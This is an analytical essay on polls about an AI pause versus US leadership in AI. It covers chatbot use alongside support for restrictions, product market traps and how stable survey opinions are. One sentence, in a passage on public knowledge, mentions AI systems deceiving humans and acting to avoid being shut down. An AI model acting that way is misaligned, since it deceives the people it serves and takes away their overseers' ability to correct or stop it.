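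Verifying a nuclear freeze would have been difficult, but parts of it were manageable. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the United States could monitor weapons deployment and full missile tests fairly well from a distance, but would have more trouble monitoring production and component tests. The Federation of American Scientists (1982) added that Soviet planners didn't know everything American intelligence could detect, which would presumably have discouraged cheating. Monitoring AI development is closer to the difficult cases. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Developers can also copy a finished model, which nobody can do with a missile.

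A nuclear freeze and an AI pause would also affect ordinary people differently. People did not use nuclear weapons in their daily lives, and a freeze promised to save money. It would have affected at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion that the Reagan administration requested for strategic forces in 1983. An AI pause could delay products that people use and pay for, as well as medical advances they hope for, which gives the public a reason to hesitate that is unrelated to China.

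Finally, by 1982 Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for 37 years. A quarter of them named war or the arms race as the country's biggest foreign policy problem. In November 1983, about 100 million watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest (discussed in Powell's 2023 thesis on nuclear fear). Pollsters could ask about nuclear weapons without explaining what they were. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and Bryson Gillette had to describe it before asking for an opinion, so its questionnaire probably influenced respondents' answers more than the freeze polls' questionnaires did.

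## Why people use chatbots while wanting development halted

Many people who want AI development halted use AI every week, whereas supporters of the nuclear freeze did not use nuclear weapons themselves. If using AI shows approval of its development, AI companies could reasonably give more weight to this use than to what these people tell pollsters.

### Rising use and worsening views

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in 2024 (The Next Web, 2026), and that about a quarter used them daily. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so the size of the increase is approximate.

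AI use at work is growing too. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. A year earlier, the shares were 45%, 23% and 10% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*).

Between Quinnipiac University's polls in April 2025 and March 2026, use of AI went up and opinion of it got worse. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults for the second poll.

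| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have used AI to create images | 16% | 24% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

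Much of the 11-point rise in people expecting harm in their own lives came from people who previously had no opinion. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

At least half of the adults who expect AI to do them more harm than good have used it. In March 2026, 55% of adults expected more harm than good and only 27% had never used AI tools, so at least 28% must have both used AI and expected it to do them more harm than good. The same calculation for April 2025 gives at least 11%. At least 27% of adults had used AI for research but trusted its information only some of the time or hardly ever.

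Bryson Gillette reports that 27% of the people who took a restrictive position on superhuman AI had never used AI tools. The other 73% presumably had. Since 64% of adults took a restrictive position, these users would make up about 47% of all adults (0.73 × 64%). Some of them may have tried a chatbot only once or twice, but at least a tenth of adults both used AI weekly and took a restrictive position. If premise 5 were true, nearly half of adults would be contradicting themselves.

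### Choosing as a consumer and judging as a citizen

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people consider what they would like to have when they act as consumers, but what their community ought to allow when they act as citizens. He described asking his students about a ski resort that Disney planned to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many of them would have enjoyed visiting the resort, but almost all thought building it would be wrong.

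Using a chatbot to draft a letter is a consumer's choice, whereas answering a poll about superintelligence means judging, as a citizen, what is good for society. Quinnipiac's results suggest that people see AI's effects on society differently from its effects on themselves. While 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

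Using a product is different from supporting its development. If Disney had built its resort at Mineral King, a student could have skied there and still thought that Disney should have left the valley alone. A sceptic could reply that judging as a citizen in a survey requires no sacrifice, so we should believe what people do over what they say. This is a fair worry about polls in general, but people's use of chatbots doesn't show whether they support developing them.

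### What one person's abstaining would achieve

Even people who try to make their private choices match their politics have little reason to give up chatbots, because one person quitting wouldn't noticeably slow AI development. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) puts estimated worldwide revenue from such tools at $14.2 billion. A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year, or about one part in 60 million of that. Three quarters of the users surveyed for the paper had no paid subscription.

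The same survey gives an estimate of how much users value AI tools. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that users would need $124.50 on average. The median was about $11. The average was much higher because a minority placed a very high value on the tools, and about 12% would have refused even $500. The offers were hypothetical, so people may have overstated or understated what they would need.

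If half of users could do without AI for a month for $11 or less, their use of it can't show much approval of anything. Quitting would also be a cheap protest, so it may seem odd that so few opponents of superintelligence do it. But someone could reasonably refuse to give up even $11 for a gesture with no effect, yet vote for a law that cost them more, because the law would bind everyone. Drivers who support a higher petrol tax are in the same position.

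### The TikTok and Instagram experiment

People can also end up using a product that they would rather nobody had, because being the only one without it would be worse. Economists call this a product market trap.

To look for such traps, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran an experiment in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student for three valuations:

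- how much money the student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on;
- how much the student would need if all the other participants at their university had been asked to deactivate too;
- how much the student would need, or would pay, to have every participant deactivate, including the student.

Real money depended on the students' answers. To value quitting alone, the researchers would later draw a sum at random and pay it to a student for deactivating only if it was at least what the student had asked for, which gave students a reason to state their true price. The students also read that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two thirds of the students at their university joined the study. In the Instagram survey, they put the chance of that at about 45% on average.

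Users wanted to be paid an average of $55 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram if they were the only ones quitting. They wanted $39 and $37 if the others had been asked to quit as well. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have everyone quit TikTok and $6 to have everyone quit Instagram.

With some simplification, these averages can show how a TikTok user values each outcome, compared with nobody on campus having the app. Everyone using it is worth −$24, and quitting alone is $55 worse, or −$79.

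| | Others keep using TikTok | Others quit |
|---|---|---|
| The student keeps using it | −$24 | About $39 |
| The student quits | −$79 | $0 |

The average student would like best to be the only one still on TikTok. Next best is for everyone to quit, then for everyone to stay, and worst is to quit alone. Tom, the imaginary supporter of an AI pause who would take the lead if the rival stopped, ranks his four outcomes in the same order, so the students are in the same kind of prisoner's dilemma. (The $39 assumes that a student who quits loses nothing once nearly everyone else has quit.)

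The individual answers also suggest a trap, as the averages do. Among TikTok users, 92% wanted to be paid to quit alone and 60% would have been better off if everyone had quit, so at least 52% fell into both groups and were in a trap. For Instagram, the shares were 86% and 46%, so at least 32% were in a trap.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, also asked students directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without each app. Among all participants, 57% said they would for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. Among users, 57% said so for Instagram but only 33% for TikTok, far below the 60% who put a negative value on TikTok when money was involved. Perhaps some students liked the idea of a month's break with their friends more than losing the app for good. The case for a TikTok trap is therefore weaker than the payments alone suggest.

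### How far chatbots resemble TikTok

Among users who stayed on an app they wished did not exist, the main reason was fear of missing out, which 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok named. This fear should matter much less for chatbots, because a chatbot can summarise a document just as well if none of the user's friends use chatbots. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 83% of users sought information from AI tools, while only 5% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll had used AI for companionship.

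In that respect, chatbots are more like map apps, which Bursztyn and colleagues tested for comparison. They found no trap with map apps, as students placed a positive value on the apps existing and only 5% would have preferred a world without them.

Saving time gives many people a reason to use AI at work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that a third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Someone who refuses to use AI may also look slow if colleagues finish their reports in half the time. Employers add to the pressure. Gallup found that, among employees whose organisations have adopted AI, those with strongly supportive managers were 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. Work can't explain all chatbot use, since about half of the users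 Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed didn't use AI for work.

The best evidence that competition leads people to use AI they have doubts about comes from parents. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments measuring how much about 2,000 parents of teenagers would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child's education. Parents answered for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The amount was more than 60%, or about $11, higher at 80% than at 20%, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026).

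Some parents, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on reasoning skills, yet they were willing to pay about as much as before. But 57% of them would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who hadn't read about the harm.

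This is close to a direct test of Sagoff's distinction. The same information changed what parents wanted for all students but barely changed what they would buy for their own child. If premise 5 were right, the two should have changed together. The sceptic's worry still applies to some extent, because only the parents' bids, not their opinions on a ban, could cost them money. But the TikTok experiment attached money to the collective choice as well, and many users still wanted everyone to quit.

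The researchers asked parents who favoured a ban, but let their own teenager use AI, to explain why. No reason was more common than the risk of falling behind, but only about 20% mentioned it. Schools are unusually competitive because they constantly compare students with each other, so this risk probably matters less to an adult using AI to plan a holiday.

No one seems to have repeated the TikTok experiment with chatbots. Even if such an experiment found no trap, people could use chatbots and want a pause on more advanced AI without contradicting themselves, because the pause would leave today's chatbots available.

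### Users and non-users

How often people use AI is related to their views on its development. In the Bryson Gillette survey, daily users were among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%. Among the people content for companies to go ahead with superhuman AI, 42% used AI tools daily. People who had never used AI were more common among those who took a restrictive position. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach among people who had never used AI, but it wasn't in the top three for those who used it at least monthly.

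Daily users also trust the industry more than adults overall do. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 44% of them would trust the head of an AI company over their member of Congress on AI regulation, while 34% would trust the member of Congress. Among all adults, 26% would trust the company head and 34% the member of Congress. In RAND's survey, people more familiar with AI cared more about US leadership in it.

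Use is therefore only weak evidence of approval. Only 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, and the three approaches most popular among daily users were all forms of regulation.

### Whether use changes people's minds

The link between use and support could arise because using AI makes people more comfortable with it, or because people who already like AI use it more. Age, sex or occupation could also affect both use and support. For example, younger people and men were more common among those content to let development of superhuman AI go ahead.

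Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, tried to rule out some of these other causes. They surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and adjusted for sex, race, education, income, party, religiosity and general attitudes to science and innovation. After these adjustments, support for further AI development was still 0.86 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who had used tools such as ChatGPT than among those who hadn't. However, their published results don't include an adjustment for age, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether use or support came first.

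People's attitudes seem to affect whether they use AI. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 59.5% of people who didn't use chatbots said they preferred not to or saw no use for them, while the rest didn't know about chatbots or how to use them. Circumstances matter too. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that Americans who use AI at work were more likely to have good jobs already, which could make them more relaxed about technology in general.

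People who use AI more don't always worry less about it. Workers who use AI frequently are twice as likely to fear losing their jobs to it, according to Gallup, perhaps because they tend to do work that AI can take over. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

National views of AI got worse as use spread, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that trying AI reliably wins people over. The share of adults who had never used AI fell by only 6 points between Quinnipiac's two polls. Even if half of these new users had become less worried, the national figure would have moved by about 3 points, and a year of bad news about jobs could easily have outweighed that.

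No panel study or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked whether people's views on a pause change when they start using chatbots. Researchers could find out by paying a random group of non-users to use one for a few months, or a random group of users to stop, and asking everyone about superintelligence before and after.

The closest experimental evidence again comes from parents. In a separate experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues told some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 80% did. Support for banning AI in schools was about the same in both groups. Hearing that more teenagers used AI didn't make parents more willing to accept it, though using it themselves might.

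## How firmly the opinions are held

Premise 6 is that respondents in these polls expressed settled opinions. An opinion can be settled in one respect but not another, so it helps to separate four properties that headline writers tend to merge.

| Property | What it means | How a pollster can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which side a person is on | Ask for support or opposition, or for a choice between positions |
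| Intensity | How strongly the person holds the view | Separate "strongly" from "somewhat", or "very concerned" from "somewhat concerned" |
| Salience | How much the issue matters when the person votes or acts | Ask people to rank issues, or whether they would reject a candidate over this one |
| Stability | Whether the person would give the same answer later | Interview the same people again |

Most published results on pausing AI or leading in it concern whether people support or oppose these goals. How strongly people hold an opinion, how long they keep it, and whether it affects their vote can't be inferred from that, or from each other. For example, someone can passionately oppose changing the clocks every spring, hold that view for life, and never cast a vote because of it.

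### People with no opinion to report

In 1964, the American political scientist Philip Converse questioned how firmly people hold their opinions on policy. He used interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

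*Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981) explains Converse's two reasons for thinking that respondents whose answers changed between interviews hadn't changed their minds. First, the national totals barely moved, so changes of mind in one direction would have had to cancel out those in the other almost exactly. Second, answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as those from 1958, whereas real changes of mind should accumulate over time and make the later answers harder to predict.

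Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and the rest had none and answered more or less at random. Such answers are called non-attitudes. If a share *c* of people have fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who take the same side both times they are asked is *c* + (1 − *c*)/2. If that share is 13/20, *c* is 30%. Converse thought that fewer than 20% had a real opinion on the question that fitted his model best, which was about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power.

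Other researchers, including Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, blamed the questions, arguing that people had stable opinions but struggled to fit them to vague wording. Converse's best reply was that people who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so the wording couldn't be the whole problem. Smith thought both sides drew the line too sharply, since there are many gradations between a firm opinion and none.

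Random answers can't explain either majority on AI, because they pull results towards an even split. If 20% of Bryson Gillette's respondents had tossed a coin to answer the question about a pause, support among the rest would have been 67.5%, above the published 64%. Someone picking a number from 0 to 10 at random would choose 6 or more only 45% of the time, but 72% of RAND's respondents did. People without opinions can create a majority only if something pushes their answers in one direction.

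Experiments show that many people will give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. In 1947, the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans which of four views they held of a fictitious "Metallic Metals Act", and 70% claimed to have an opinion. Around 1980, George Bishop asked whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which was also fictitious. A third of respondents took a side, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019).

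Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, tested three more invented issues and attributed the answers largely to pressure from the way the question was put and how interviewers treated a "don't know". Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, found that a significant minority of Britons would also evaluate policies that didn't exist.

Surveys can easily reduce the pressure to give an opinion by offering "don't know" as an explicit option. This typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 points, according to Smith. In a 1978 American experiment that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, offering the option raised the share from 4.7% to 22.4%.

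Companies really do intend to build superintelligence, unlike the Metallic Metals Act, a fictitious law that pollsters once asked people about. The most detailed surveys also describe superintelligence before asking for a view. People who read the description and dislike the idea are giving a sincere reaction, even if they have only just formed it, but they may not hold the same view a month later.

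### Two majorities from mixed feelings

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explained unstable answers differently. They thought most people have plenty of relevant ideas, and that the trouble is that the ideas conflict. Their theory has three assumptions:

- On most issues, most people hold considerations on both sides, a consideration being any reason to favour one side.
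- People answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
- Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but anything a person has thought about recently has a better chance, including whatever the questionnaire has just mentioned.

In a 1987 test, interviewers asked people what they were thinking. When people had to talk through an issue before answering, roughly three quarters showed some conflict on each of the three issues tested, which were guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Among people who explained themselves just after answering, the balance of their remarks predicted their answers well, with a correlation of about 0.7.

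One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in the first interview because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher could have ticked "strongly" both times, so a strong answer isn't necessarily a stable one.

The theory can explain both majorities on AI even if the public is evenly torn. Suppose everyone has ten thoughts about AI, five in favour of holding back and five in favour of pressing on, and answers with whichever comes to mind first. A neutral question would divide people equally. If a question about danger made each cautious thought twice as likely to come first as each of the others, the odds would be 10 to 5, and two thirds of people would choose to hold back. A question about China could do the same for the other five thoughts, and two thirds would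 want to press on.

If people averaged three thoughts instead of using one, each majority would rise to 74%. Nobody in this example changes their mind between questions or needs to notice a conflict. If a question mentioned both danger and China, the public would split evenly again, which is roughly what Politico found when it asked about slowing down and potentially falling behind.

Coppock and Green (2022) suggest why people might not reconcile the two answers. In their experiments, changing one of a person's opinions often left related opinions unchanged, even among people whose views normally went together. A frightening news story about AI might therefore raise support for a pause without reducing the wish to beat China.

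The example depends on many assumptions, and real questions don't always have such an effect. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) found that changing how questions framed an issue altered the pattern of support in only two of four areas. Zaller later acknowledged that the theory, as developed in a well-known book, had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape.

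The AI polls partly fit the theory. People who know more about politics voice more considerations, and people who scored high on Bryson Gillette's knowledge questions likewise accepted more reasons both for and against superhuman AI. But when they had to choose a position, most of them chose a restrictive one. If they were evenly torn, they should have split evenly, so the cautious considerations seem to outweigh the others, at least for them.

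Conditional preferences would also make support for a pause fall when a question mentions China. But someone with a conditional preference has a settled ranking of outcomes and would give the same answer next month if the question specified the same conditions, while someone with mixed feelings might answer differently.

### Strong feelings and thin knowledge

The 64% support for a pause in Bryson Gillette's poll combines people who support it "strongly" with those who support it "somewhat". The poll's question on superhuman AI gives a rough indication of how strongly people feel, since the 30% who chose "never" could have chosen a milder option.

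In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. Opinion was more intense on guardrails, which 74% called very important and 17% somewhat important. The wish to lead in AI is closer in intensity to this fear than to the demand for guardrails, since only about four in ten people chose the strongest answers in the RAND and Pew polls.

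Few people say they have no opinion. Bryson Gillette's three groups of positions on superhuman AI add up to 96%, which leaves about 4%. Only 2% gave no opinion on Quinnipiac's question about human survival, but 12% gave none when Quinnipiac asked whether they worried more about people misusing AI or about autonomous AI agents. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that 20% were unsure whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, such as developing weapons, within the next few years.

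People are more willing to say how they feel than to predict what will happen. This isn't unreasonable, since not knowing what something will do can be a reason to worry about it. But we would also expect this pattern if some of the 96% formed their opinions during the survey.

Public knowledge was limited. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues found that 44% of Americans were unaware that leading AI companies were aiming for superintelligence. The figure has probably fallen since, because the companies have talked so much about this goal. Bryson Gillette's survey can't be used to measure the change, because respondents were told about the companies' plans before being asked for their views.

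A survey in late 2025 tested what people knew about AI. Just under half of respondents correctly judged that AI can already deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Bryson Gillette called public knowledge "broad, but not deep". Only half of adults had thought about AI's long-term impact with any frequency. Those who scored low on knowledge were especially likely not to have thought about it, yet 70% of them were concerned.

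Worry rose with knowledge, as did support for restrictions, which suggests that the concern was not just the unconsidered kind Converse had in mind. About half of all respondents thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies built it without proper safeguards. The share was 67% among those who scored high on knowledge and 30% among those who scored low.

### Whether the issue decides votes

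A few days before the midterm elections of November 2026, Mousicos suggested that fear of AI might influence who would control Congress. The poll behind that suggestion measured whether people opposed building superintelligence, but not whether they would put AI ahead of prices or healthcare when voting. Support for the nuclear freeze was similarly a poor guide to the 1984 election, which Reagan won despite opposing the freeze.

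Fortune reports that the Associated Press and NORC found Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, so even a voter who cares about superintelligence more than anything else could see no reason to switch parties.

People did vote directly on one part of the AI industry, its data centres. On 3 November, people in ten states voted on 41 local data centre measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are much better evidence of how much people care about the issue than survey answers are, because people turned out and, in some places, may have turned away jobs and tax revenue.

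Opposition to local data centres is poor evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) were among the main reasons. Those objections would apply equally to a data centre used for file storage. They would also disappear if the company built in the next county, where it could train the same model.

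Some of the opposition to data centres does seem to be about AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, fewer voters wanted to ban new local data centres when the alternative included rules for AI, even though such rules wouldn't reduce water use. Still, a town that votes no has hardly any effect on whether companies build superintelligence or whether the country leads in AI, so someone who wants the United States to win the race could vote against a nearby data centre without much inconsistency.

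### Results that keep coming back

Polls on the pace of AI have been fairly stable, whereas we might expect them to vary widely if people were making up their answers. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In late July, YouGov (2026) found that 63% thought so, while 24% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. Pew's February poll and the Associated Press and NORC's September poll found almost the same share as the July poll.

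The drop from 71% to 63% is larger than chance would normally produce, so either opinion shifted over the summer or small differences between the questions affected the answers. In all four polls, however, more than six in ten people gave the same answer.

Quinnipiac University's results were also steady. In September, 53% expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, slightly fewer than in March. The September interviews followed a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents, so the figure should have risen if people's answers merely reflected the latest news.

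In the same poll, 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). People with no opinions would not have split so unevenly.

The results on human survival are less solid. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Eighteen months later, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned that AI could "potentially threaten human survival." Fear may have grown, but Quinnipiac's wording also describes a much less certain outcome. Not all of this fear was about superintelligence, since 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

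General attitudes to AI can also reverse. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that Americans had become less positive about AI in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes. The change was greatest among young adults.

### What steady totals can hide

Support for a pause can hold steady even if many people change their minds. If 64% support one in two polls, as many as 72% of people could have changed sides in between, with 36% leaving the majority and another 36% joining it.

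American opinion on an earlier rival followed a similar but less extreme pattern. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. In Zaller and Feldman's figures, support for cooperation was 41% in January and 43% in June. Yet only half of the respondents gave the same answer both times. About 13% switched sides, and the rest moved into or out of a middle position or "unsure".

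A government planning a referendum can rely on a steady level of support even if the individual supporters keep changing. But a politician who wants to know whether supporters of a pause would still back it after a year of arguments about China needs to know how individuals' opinions change.

That takes a panel study with at least three interviews. With only two, nobody can tell random answers from real changes of mind. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on, a standard formula estimates how reliable the answers are:

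reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃

Suppose all three correlations are 0.4. Reliability is then 0.4, so the answers are mostly noise around opinions that aren't changing. If *r*₁₃ is only 0.16, reliability is 1, and people have really been changing their minds. (The formula assumes that the question works equally well each time.)

The noise could still come from people without opinions or from a bad question. To tell which, interviewers could ask what came to mind, as in the 1987 study, and check whether people who were already interested in AI answered more consistently. They should also offer an explicit "don't know". The questions should cover a pause without stated terms, the importance of leading, and a pause with stated terms, such as China having joined under inspection. If answers fluctuate only when no terms are stated, the fluctuation comes from what people assume about China.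 If answers about both kinds of pause fluctuate, mixed feelings are the better explanation. NORC and Gallup both have standing panels, so they could reinterview the same people.

### Which opinion is firmer

For now, the wish to lead in AI looks firmer than support for a pause. In Converse's panel, party loyalty was far more stable than opinion on any policy, and opinions on policies that affected a visible group of people were more stable than opinions on the means of achieving a goal. The wish to lead concerns people's own country and a familiar rival, while a pause is a means and applies to a technology that pollsters have to explain.

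Support for a halt depends more on which alternatives a poll offers than support for national leadership does, as the AI Policy Institute found when it asked people to choose between a temporary ban and guardrails. In three polls with different wording, between 72% and 79% of people said leadership was at least somewhat important, although no pollster has tested it against as many alternatives.

Many people seem to have a steady but mild wish for their country to lead, and they put it well below safety when they have to rank the two. The general wish for caution is probably firmer, since large majorities have expressed it almost every way pollsters have asked, except when caution clearly meant giving up the lead.

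Premise 6 is therefore fairly safe for caution and for a mild wish to lead, but doubtful for a halt. Around 30% of adults may be committed to a halt. That share chose "never" in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey and stopping in Quinnipiac's September poll, though both polls offered milder options.
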